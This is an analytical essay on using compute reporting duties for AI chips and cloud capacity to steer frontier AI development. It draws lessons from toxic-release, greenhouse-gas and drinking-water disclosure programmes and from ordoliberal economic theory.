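# Compute reporting duties for AI chips and cloud capacity as a way to steer frontier AI development

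## What compute is, and what a duty to report it asks for

In AI, "compute" means computing power. A compute reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about large amounts of it. The duty can apply to companies that make AI chips, own them, rent them out, or use them to build AI models. The United States adopted an early version in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government of very large training runs and very large collections of chips. The European Union's AI Act contains a related duty.

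A reporting duty does not stop a company from building whatever it had planned once it has filed its report. People who favour such duties think reporting can still make a difference, above all for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their reasoning starts with the hardware.

### Training, running and counting

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers, or weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, chips process a huge body of text, images or other data and adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Using the trained model to produce answers is called inference. One training run needs far more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that, in total, more compute goes into running models than into training them. *Computing Power and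 the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

Regulation still focuses mostly on training, because training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment and happens in few places. A single copy of a finished model runs on fairly modest hardware, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, so an authority that waits until people are using a model may never find all the places where it runs.

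Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip or group of chips performs per second. Nvidia's H100, which is often used as a reference chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The 2023 US duty applied to training runs above 10^26 operations. At peak speed, a run of that size would take one H100 about 3,200 years, or 20,000 H100s about 59 days. Real runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

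Those 20,000 chips would have to form a cluster, meaning many AI chips on a fast network that lets them work on one training run. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of about that size, which Amazon had already announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. An H100 cost around $40,000 in the year of its release, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), so the chips alone would cost about $800 million. Compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Clusters grew because developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

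US export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a chip by its speed and by the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By industry convention it counts as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula also multiplies by bit length to put both on one scale. The main threshold in the US chip controls is 4,800 TPP. In the worked example in the Federal Register (2025), a chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest score counts. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824.

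Lawmakers can add up the scores of many chips and attach a duty to the total, but they have chosen very different thresholds. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a US rule of November 2026 on renting compute to companies from China and certain other countries applies above 12 million TPP. That is roughly 760 H100s. The draft treaty would cover any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold that three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed.

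Engineers can also design around a formula of this sort. After the first US chip controls, in October 2022, Nvidia released the A800 and H800. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), these used basically the same chips as the restricted models, with slower connections to other hardware. A year after the first controls, the US government revised its test to also include "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip.

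### From designer to renter

An AI chip passes through many companies before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia designs the most widely used chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Packaging firms then enclose the chip, often together with its memory. Companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo build the chips into servers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server makers, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The servers end up in a data centre, whose owner either uses them or rents out their computing power as a cloud provider.

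A company's place in this chain affects what it could report. The company that runs a chip factory knows how many chips it has made and for which designer, but it has no particular reason to know who will train a model on them. Chips become harder to trace further along the chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a handful of large distributors selling to a diffuse, worldwide network of small resellers, and concludes that tracking the paperwork for every chip would not be feasible. Nvidia and the server makers are also not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, though they may not avoid that knowledge by refusing to look.

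The last step, from data centre to renter, involves no shipment. Many frontier developers rent their chips from a cloud provider or have a partnership with one, while others, such as Google and Meta, own theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice. Yet the cloud provider may be the best-informed party in the chain. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that providers already hold billing data and basic technical data about each customer. They think this is probably enough to work out how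 much compute a job used and whether it was a large training run. Providers cannot tell from it what data the customer trained on.

### Why compute and not data or algorithms

AI developers need skilled people and three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through compute, and they credit T. Hwang with drawing attention to it in 2018. Several of the group worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover. They disagreed among themselves about which compute policies, if any, were desirable, so their paper is better read as an argument about what is possible than as a plea for reporting.

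Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large clusters occupy buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. It is quantifiable, because chips come in countable units with published specifications. Finally, several steps of its supply chain have only a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to track it.

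The argument is good, but it is comparative, and each property has limits. A satellite image may show a data centre without revealing what runs inside, and most large data centres contain mainly general-purpose computers. An owner could also, at extra expense, hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant. If developers learned to train frontier models across many scattered sites, clusters would become harder to spot.

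The rental market makes compute less excludable. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that for several years, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. BIS now maintains that supplying these companies through rentals had been unlawful since 2023.

Counting chips is easy only if their owner is honest. In a 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald, US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and set up non-working replicas, with copied serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

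A chip count indicates the most computation a cluster could perform, while a figure for a training run indicates how much a developer used, and methods for measuring the latter are not fully standardised. Neither number measures danger. More training compute tends to produce more capable general-purpose models, but a specialised model, in biology for instance, may be risky with much less compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so over time a fixed legal threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

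### Four kinds of duty

"Reporting" can loosely cover several legal duties that work quite differently.

| Duty | Who must act | Who learns what | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The company sends information to an authority without waiting for a request | The authority, usually in confidence | A penalty for the missing or false report; the underlying activity stays lawful |
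| Publication | The company makes information public | Everyone, including rivals | A penalty, and outsiders can notice the gap for themselves |
| Record-keeping | The company stores information | No outsider, until an authority asks | A penalty, though the breach may surface only when an authority asks |
| Licence requirement | The company applies, and an authority decides before the company may act | The authority, which can refuse permission if it learns too little | The activity itself is unlawful, with civil or criminal penalties |

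Exporters of AI chips already have both reporting and record-keeping duties. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter must file its details electronically. This is a reporting duty in the strict sense because BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can read the filing and the public cannot. Exporters must also keep records, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the general rules do not require logs of which chips are where. BIS requires more of data centres that it has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and also report twice a year.

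Heim and colleagues make a similar distinction between keeping records and reporting them. They would often have cloud providers keep information and disclose it only when an authority has legal grounds to ask, but they see a stronger case for automatic reports when a customer starts a large training run. Confidentiality matters in either case. Sastry and colleagues warn that an authority holding every frontier developer's plans would be an unusually attractive target for spies. Publishing those plans would also reveal them to rivals.

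Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal information request that the act covers unless the request displays a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget.

A licence requirement can demand more information than any of the other duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to customers in China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200, that also stay within a limit on memory speed. To qualify, the seller must disclose how many units it has shipped to US customers, ship no more than half that number to China and Macau, and have an independent US laboratory test the product. A seller that provides all the required information can still be refused a licence. The November 2026 rule also combines duties. It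 requires a licence above its TPP threshold and leads exporters to keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which establish who its customers are and who owns them.

### Five ways a report might steer without an order

A report has to influence conduct less directly than a licence, which permits or refuses an activity, and it might do so in at least five ways.

1. Companies may behave more carefully because they know that an authority is watching.
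2. Companies may plan around the threshold, for instance by keeping a training run just below it.
3. The authority may use what it learns to write better rules later.
4. Investors, journalists, customers or campaigners who see the data may put pressure on the company.
5. Companies or states may make promises to one another that they would not otherwise trust, because someone can now check them.

The routes do not all require the same reporting duty, and some may not have good results. The fourth route works only if the authority shares some of the reports. The second may lead to smaller training runs, or only to runs that appear smaller in the reports.

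Writers on compute have mostly focused on the third and fifth routes. Sastry and colleagues compare an authority that forecasts AI progress from compute data to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its scenarios, and they argue that states will more readily sign agreements whose terms they can verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds a version of the first route, that verification can deter deliberate violations, but stresses that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The Cold War "missile gap" is a cautionary precedent for the fifth route. Mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure for a larger American programme, and better information might have eased that pressure. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases transparency could make a race between developers worse.

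## What environmental disclosure has achieved: toxic releases and greenhouse gases

Environmental law has a longer record with reporting duties than AI law does. Since the late 1980s, US manufacturers have had to disclose publicly how much toxic material they release, and several governments have since required companies to report greenhouse gas emissions. Most of these rules require publication, whereas compute reports would usually go to an authority in confidence. That limits what we can learn about AI from the environmental record, but economists have studied the record closely, and their disagreements about it are useful.

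### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The US Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which helped towns prepare for such accidents. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, recount that Congress also added a little-noticed, last-minute requirement that manufacturers tell the public each year about their routine releases of toxic chemicals, most of which were intentional and legal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects the figures in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

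The original duty applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. A plant had to report on a listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. Every plant filed the same form for each chemical, and the law required EPA to make the data available both electronically and on paper. The drafters created the first list, of just over 300 substances, by merging two lists that officials in New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own purposes.

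The inventory sets no limit on releases, so a plant that reports a million pounds complies as fully as one that reports a thousand. EPA and most environmental groups took little interest in the idea, which looked weak compared with legal limits backed by penalties.

In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry denounced the figure as paranoia. The first TRI reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller credit those numbers with adding momentum to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, a case of a government using what it learned from reports to write stricter rules on toxic air pollution.

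Reported releases then fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, counting only the chemicals and industries covered throughout. They dropped 37% in the first five years but only 10% in the next five. EPA officials said the decline slowed because companies had made the quick, inexpensive changes first and a booming economy was pushing production up.

The data also became easier to access in 1998, when the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter a postal code and see the polluters in their county. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical manufacturers' trade association warned its members that they would have to start making further cuts.

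### Reporting greenhouse gases

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program applies a similar duty to climate pollution. It grew out of a 2008 congressional mandate and began collecting data in 2010, according to ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*. According to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026), industrial sites must report if they directly emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, and suppliers of fuels and industrial gases must report if their products would eventually release that much. Because the test for sites covers direct emissions, a data centre that runs on grid electricity would normally fall outside it.

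The programme's future is uncertain. On September 16, 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end the reporting duty for 46 of the 47 source categories (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). Some parts of the oil and gas industry would remain covered, but their duty would be suspended until 2034. EPA says the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment".

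As of November 2026, EPA has neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal, so the existing rules still bind more than 8,000 facilities. In October, EPA (2026) postponed the reports on 2025 emissions for the second time, from October 30, 2026 to March 10, 2027. Reports on 2026 emissions are due three weeks after that. The National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that two environmental groups sued on October 22 over the latest delay. Several states are extending their own programmes. California's first company-wide reports were due on November 10, and the state must publish them within 90 days.

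The United Kingdom introduced mandatory carbon disclosure for listed companies in 2013. *Emission Impossible* (2025) explains that the current rules, called Streamlined Energy and Carbon Reporting, also require reporting of global energy use and cover large limited liability partnerships as well as quoted companies.

### Did investors punish polluters?

Economists first looked for the effects of the toxics data in the stock market. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied EPA's first release of the figures, in June 1989. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of the release.

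That figure rests on an event study, a method that compares a share's actual return on a given day with the return one would have expected:

abnormal return = r − (α + β × m)

Here r is the share's return on the day, m is the whole market's return, and α and β describe how the share moved with the market beforehand. If many companies show negative abnormal returns on the day of an announcement, it probably contained bad news for them.

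Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries did. Investor pressure could explain this, but these companies may instead have cut more because they were the dirtiest, with the most waste to cut and the cheapest ways of cutting it. Graham and Miller report a pattern of this kind in the late 1990s, when plants with large releases reduced them by 7% over two years while those with smaller releases increased theirs by 4%.

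There is also a statistical problem, which Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, was the first to point out. EPA released the data for every company on the same day. The earlier studies treated each company's abnormal return as an independent observation, yet anything else that happened that day could have moved many of the shares together. If N companies have abnormal returns with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

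(σ² / N) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With no correlation, the term in square brackets is 1 and has no effect. But for 100 companies with a correlation of just 0.05, the variance is almost six times as large, and the true margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide as a study assuming independence would calculate, so a result that looks solid could easily be noise.

When Bui corrected for this in a sample of oil companies, almost no significant abnormal returns remained. That does not refute Hamilton, whose sample covered all industries, and oil investors may have been paying attention to other things. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) offers some support for a market reaction in Europe. It used a model that estimates companies' returns jointly and found negative abnormal returns for German companies when a European emissions register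 was published.

Even a real fall in share prices may reflect expected costs rather than investors' dislike of pollution. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, reviewed research on oil spills, chemical accidents and enforcement actions. Several studies found that share prices fell only by about as much as investors expected the company to pay in penalties and clean-up costs, with no further loss for a damaged reputation. Cohen, who had co-written the 1997 study, still thought the TRI had clearly made companies cleaner, but warned against assuming that other disclosure programmes would do the same.

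### Carbon reports and water bills

Studies of greenhouse gas reporting can use a better design, because some companies had to report and similar ones did not. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared British listed companies with other European companies before and after the 2013 rule. They subtracted the change in the other companies' emissions from the change in the British companies' emissions. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of whatever affected both groups, such as a recession across Europe. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group.

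The method assumes that, without the new rule, the two groups would have followed the same trend. Any other change that affected only British companies in those years would distort the estimate. The size of the estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. A 2020 draft by Downar and colleagues had put the reduction at 14–18%. The published figure is more trustworthy, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact number.

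Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, also found that US facilities emitted less after disclosure began. Tomar attributes this to managers being able to compare their plants with their competitors' and see where they were doing badly.

Drinking water is perhaps the most informative case. A 1996 law required US water suppliers to send customers, or make available to them, an annual report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, examined 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Among suppliers that had to mail the report, the requirement reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

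A national follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), found a similar effect. It matched suppliers that were similar before the rule and compared their outcomes afterwards. Violations of health standards fell by around a third, and the improvement lasted for at least four years. Having a report at all mattered more than how it reached customers.

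It is less clear why the suppliers improved. Water suppliers are local monopolies, so unhappy customers could hardly go elsewhere. In an earlier commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure more plausible. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because they already had to monitor violations and report them to the state. In the national study, however, Baker and colleagues found that the effect did not vary with customers' income, race or politics, which counts against political pressure. They concluded that suppliers had probably learned from compiling the reports and improved their procedures, but they had no data on those procedures and reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations.

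Whatever the mechanism, the suppliers' earlier duty to report is important for AI. They were already reporting to an authority when the 1996 law came in, and that alone had not produced the drop of about a third. The drop is therefore the effect of also telling customers. Enforceable limits on contaminants were in place throughout, so this case is not evidence of what disclosure would do without them.

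### How much of the improvement was real?

Companies calculated most TRI figures themselves. The law let them estimate instead of measure, and choose among several estimating methods. EPA checked only samples of about 50 plants. A company could lower its reported total by changing its method or reclassifying the same activity. For instance, if a plant relabeled "on-site recycling" as "in-process recovery", the waste no longer appeared in the report.

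For *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, Natan and Miller (1998) telephoned plants to ask why their numbers had changed. According to Graham and Miller, half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 were "paper changes" rather than real cuts. Changes in reporting could also raise the figures. When the pulp and paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold. Still, the programme may have cut pollution by much less than the 46% it seems to have achieved.

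Water data have a similar weakness. A federal audit cited by Baker and colleagues estimated that states correctly passed on to EPA only 76% of health violations and about 16% of failures to monitor or report. Some Massachusetts suppliers also appear to have timed or chosen their samples to avoid finding a violation. If this became more common after 1998, part of the measured improvement would not be real. Checking would have required paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers.

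Changes in what must be counted can matter just as much. EPA added 286 chemicals and chemical categories for 1995 alone, and its *Year-to-Year Comparison of Toxics Release Inventory Data* tells readers to compare only a consistent set of chemicals over time. The 46% figure uses such a set. Rule changes also altered which industries appeared to pollute most. Metal mines first reported for 1998, and a year later 108 of them accounted for 4.0 billion pounds of releases, against 2.3 billion from about 20,700 manufacturing plants. Rule changes could also lower the total. OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* notes that the small fall announced for 2004 came mainly from new reporting standards for mining, without which releases would have risen slightly.

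Thresholds also let a plant lower its reported releases by more than it cuts its actual ones. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a listed chemical can stop reporting on it by using 600 pounds less, and its remaining releases then disappear from the total as though it had eliminated them. Companies could also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, whether or not it was safer. Cohen suggests that a company near the top of the list of polluters could turn a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier.

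Threshold avoidance probably distorted the national totals little, because 50 of almost 21,000 plants produced 31% of manufacturers' releases in 1999, and plants of that size could not get below 10,000 pounds. Lawmakers can also lower a threshold, as Washington State has just done for electric power companies. From 2027, these companies must report any emissions above zero instead of only those above 10,000 metric tons.

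The hardest objection to answer is that other laws also reduced releases. EPA had no toxics data from before the TRI, so nobody can compare releases with and without it. Bui tried to get around this by studying oil refineries in detail. Their reported toxic air emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995, even though they produced more fuel. They had not simply switched to unlisted ingredients, which is difficult because crude oil makes up more than 90% of a refinery's inputs. The reduction looked real, but Bui traced much of it to ordinary limits on other air pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides. The equipment refineries installed to meet those limits also captured toxic chemicals.

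*Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* found that EPA's later rules directly targeting toxic air pollution brought little or no extra reduction at refineries. Direct limits on toxics therefore do not seem to have caused the decline in toxic releases. But this finding does not rebut Bui's argument, which concerns limits on non-toxic pollutants.

In Bui's account, the most likely way disclosure helped was by giving state and local governments data that they used to regulate. Refineries were cleaner in states that had set numerical goals for reducing toxics. This evidence is only suggestive, because Bui classified the states by their rules as of 1999, after the emissions under study. Some states may also have set goals because their industries were already improving.

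Disclosure may also reach residents. Bui and a co-author had earlier found that TRI data had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts. But the economist Nicholas Sanders found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory expanded.

Disclosure appears to have reduced pollution in several settings, cutting British carbon emissions by about a tenth and water violations by about a third. It probably also reduced toxic releases, but by less than the headline number, and nobody has measured the effect well. Cohen compares disclosure to a tax on emissions, since a government cannot know in advance how much either will reduce pollution, and adds that disclosure might not reduce it at all.

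### What would have to be true of compute

Disclosure seems to have worked best under four conditions: the published number measured something close to the harm, readers could compare companies, some readers could act on what they learned, and companies had cheap ways to improve. None of these studies deals with AI, so applying their lessons to compute is an inference. Compute does poorly on most of the four conditions.

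**The reported measures differ in how closely they track harm.** A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a company emits it, and the national water study counted only violations of health-based standards, not procedural ones such as a missed test. Pounds of toxic chemicals are a cruder measure because the TRI did not weight them by toxicity or by how many people they reached. A company could therefore leave the "top polluter" list without addressing its most dangerous emissions. Between 1995 and 1999, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell faster than releases overall, but releases of styrene and formaldehyde, among the largest in that group, rose by more than 20%.

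Compute is further from the harm because it is an input. Its closest equivalent in the TRI would be the quantity of chemicals a plant *uses*, which industry repeatedly kept out of the inventory by citing trade secrets and paperwork. Input figures alone would have suggested that refineries were getting dirtier between 1987 and 1992. They bought more of three major groups of toxic materials over that period but released 1.7% to 22% less of them, depending on the group. Similarly, a developer's training compute could rise while its safety testing improved, or fall because better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to reach a dangerous ability.

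Compute would be easier to compare between companies than toxic releases or greenhouse gas emissions, because it is easier to count. But publication delays would be a problem. The EPA took up to 18 months to release Toxics Release Inventory data. If the compute used for notable models keeps doubling about every six months, an 18-month-old figure would be about one-eighth of the current level.

Comparison could also backfire by encouraging AI developers to acquire more compute. Corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they closely watched competitors' disclosures to see who was leading and who was behind. No manufacturer wants to have the highest toxic releases, but a frontier developer that learns it is behind in compute has an obvious reason to buy or rent more chips.

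**Easy ways to improve.** Better cleaning and maintenance and simple substitutions contributed much to the early fall in toxic releases. More efficient algorithms would let a developer reduce its compute without giving up much, but they would leave the model's abilities, and so presumably its risks, about the same. So would splitting work to keep each run below a threshold. These changes would be like switching to an unlisted chemical or reducing releases only on paper. Some precautions that might make a model safer, such as more testing before release, could even *raise* the compute total if the count included them.

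**Readers who can respond.** The TRI studies concentrated on investors, who might well respond to compute in the opposite direction. A toxic release is waste and a possible future legal bill, whereas a company can sell compute or use it to build a better product. Amazon voluntarily announced a cluster of about 20,000 H100s, and a chemical company would be unlikely to advertise its emissions that way. An event study of published compute figures could plausibly find that share prices rose for the companies with the largest numbers, though some investors might worry about the cost.

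Publication can also expose trade secrets. A company official told Cohen that, as an experiment in industrial espionage, he had tried to reconstruct his own company's production process using only public information, such as emissions data and permits, and had come within a few percentage points. Frontier developers would have similar fears about publishing details of their training runs, which is one reason proposals for compute reporting favour confidentiality.

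Local residents, journalists and shareholders, however, cannot respond to confidential reports. Such reports could still affect government, or the company itself if measuring its compute taught it something. The effect on the company seems weak for a frontier developer, which already has every reason to track its most expensive input. The effect on government has better support. Bui considered it the most likely route for the TRI, and the first toxics totals helped to produce the 1990 amendments in this way. This route requires an authority that has the power to make rules and wants to use it.

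Outside users can also defend a public inventory when the agency running it loses interest. EPA received more than 50,000 comments on its plan to repeal greenhouse gas reporting. According to the National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), some came from businesses that wanted to keep at least part of the programme because they used its data to satisfy foreign governments and to show that US products had low emissions. Colorado, which had relied on EPA's reporting software, made its own forms when the software was not ready. Confidential compute reports would have few outside users of this kind, so a government could drop them with much less resistance.

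## The ordoliberal model, and what happened when markets had to publish prices

Pollution registers influence companies by informing outsiders, while ordoliberalism, a German school of economics and law, relies on the rules under which companies compete. It holds that the state should write and enforce those rules and leave companies to decide what to produce and what to charge. The school developed at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s and helped to shape West Germany's economy after the Second World War. Its founders thought hard about how a government can influence an industry without running it, and a compute reporting duty attempts something similar.

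### Framework and process

Walter Eucken (2006), in *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, an article first published in German in 1949, drew lessons from the nineteenth century. He disagreed with the usual description of that period as one in which the state stayed out of the economy, because states had written strict laws on property, contracts, companies and patents that businesses used every day. But he thought governments had neglected the economic order, meaning the forms that markets and banking take, such as whether sellers compete or belong to a cartel. They assumed that good forms would develop by themselves.

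That assumption failed, in Eucken's view, because buyers and sellers try to escape competition wherever they can. Three bakers in a medieval town had no reason to compete if they could agree on a price. When such agreements spread, prices stop reflecting scarcity. A monopolist may destroy stock or leave machines idle, which makes goods look scarcer than they are. The groups that gain from this then press the government for tariffs and other laws that strengthen their position, which gives them more influence over later laws.

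Ordoliberals therefore distinguish two kinds of economic policy. *Ordnungspolitik*, or ordering policy, sets and enforces the framework within which people trade. *Prozesspolitik*, or process policy, intervenes in the trading itself, for instance by fixing a price or supporting a particular company. The business ethicist Wörsdörfer explains in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) that the school rejects process policy because officials make it case by case. Nobody can predict their decisions, and interest groups will lobby behind closed doors for any that could favour them.

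The distinction is not entirely clear-cut. Eucken counted both the actual structure of a market and the way people interpret the law as part of the economic order, because the same statutes can produce a monopoly in one industry and competition in another. A government that maintains the framework therefore has to keep watching the market and sometimes use its judgement.

Eucken's fullest list of principles appeared in a book published after his death. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*, sets them out in a table. Eight "constituent" principles create a competitive order:

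- a competitive economy as the basic aim;
- stable money;
- open markets;
- private property;
- freedom of contract;
- liability, so that whoever makes a decision also bears its losses;
- steadiness in economic policy;
- the interdependence of all these principles, since each one works badly without the others.

Four "regulating" principles deal with problems that remain even in a competitive economy. The state should correct market power, redistribute some income, make companies pay for damage they do to others, and respond to abnormal supply, as when falling wages push people to work longer hours. The principles also limit one another. Freedom of contract, for example, does not include the freedom to set up a cartel.

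Private power worried Eucken as much as state power did. According to Wörsdörfer, he saw three threats to freedom: large companies and cartels, organised groups that claim to speak for a collective, and big government. He thought each could strengthen the others. The economist John Maynard Keynes had proposed in 1926 that semi-independent bodies, guided only by the public good, should run parts of the economy. Eucken replied that such bodies would pursue their members' interests and fight one another with strikes, lockouts and embargoes until the state had to step in. In Germany between the wars, employers and unions had increasingly needed state mediation to settle labour conditions. Eucken had also lived under a centrally directed economy, which joined economic power to political power and left people dependent on both. He thought competition was the only remaining option that could work.

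### Foucault's two lectures

The French philosopher Michel Foucault discussed ordoliberalism at length in a 1979 lecture course, later published as *The Birth of Biopolitics*. Two of his ideas bear on indirect steering. They are easy to confuse because both concern government by rules, but he presented them five weeks apart and was discussing different groups of economists.

On 14 February he described the German school's "framework policy". Earlier liberals had asked which parts of life a government may intervene in, while the ordoliberals asked how it should intervene. One of them, Leonhard Miksch, accepted that a liberal government might intervene as often as a planning one, provided its interventions were different in nature.

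Foucault's main example was a 1952 text by Eucken on European farming, which tariffs had long kept out of the market economy. Eucken wanted the state to change the conditions around farming until a market could work, rather than support farm prices or subsidise unprofitable farms. The state would help surplus workers move away, supply better equipment and fertiliser, train farmers, rewrite the laws on inheritance and tenancy, and reallocate land. If necessary, it would even try to alter the climate. An indirect policy like this can still be very intrusive, because the government changes so much around prices even though it does little to prices themselves.

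Framework policy also differs from older liberalism in what it demands of the state. Vogelmann (2012), in *Neosocial Market Economy*, reads the lectures as a history of where governments look for the truth about their own performance. Classical liberals looked to market prices to tell whether a government was interfering too much, and thought its task was to leave the market room. Ordoliberals went further and built the state around the market, using competition as the standard for everything the state did.

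The other passage comes from the lecture of 21 March, which dealt with how American economists such as Gary Becker and George Stigler analysed crime. They assumed that even a violent or disturbed offender responds to some extent to gains and losses. One 1973 proposal on illegal drugs would have kept prices high to deter new users, and low for addicts, who would otherwise steal to pay for a dose. It would have changed the terms on which people choose without trying to change their characters. Foucault saw in such ideas the outline of a society that acts "on the rules of the game rather than on the players", and he called this an "environmental" type of intervention, in the sense of a person's surroundings.

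The phrase is therefore not an accurate summary of ordoliberalism, although Foucault's notes for the lecture describe the American approach as a radicalised version of the German one. Framework policy aims for a competitive market, whereas environmental intervention can serve any goal for which people respond to incentives.

Specialists on the Freiburg School broadly accept Foucault's account of it. Goldschmidt and Rauchenschwandtner (2018), in *The Philosophy of Social Market Economy*, call it very accurate, apart from some "schematic" simplifications. They also correct his claim that Eucken kept silent under the Nazis. They point out that Eucken spoke for the opposition at Freiburg while the philosopher Martin Heidegger was rector there, and later belonged to circles that discussed resistance and a post-war order. They do not blame Foucault much for the error, because for a long time hardly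 anyone had studied Eucken's part in the resistance.

Goldschmidt and Rauchenschwandtner's other objection matters more for regulating concentrated industries. They think Foucault overrated the idea of "as-if" competition, which holds that a monopoly does little harm if it charges what it would charge in a competitive market, perhaps because it fears that high prices would attract new rivals. The idea came mainly from Miksch, and other members of the school disputed it.

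Foucault also reported, drawing largely on Wilhelm Röpke and the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, that neoliberals regarded monopoly as something that intrudes on markets from outside, usually through state privileges. Eucken's 1949 article fits poorly with that view, because its bakers need no help from the state. Abolishing privileges would be enough if they were the only source of monopoly, but if companies always look for ways to stop competing, a government needs continuing information about what they are doing.

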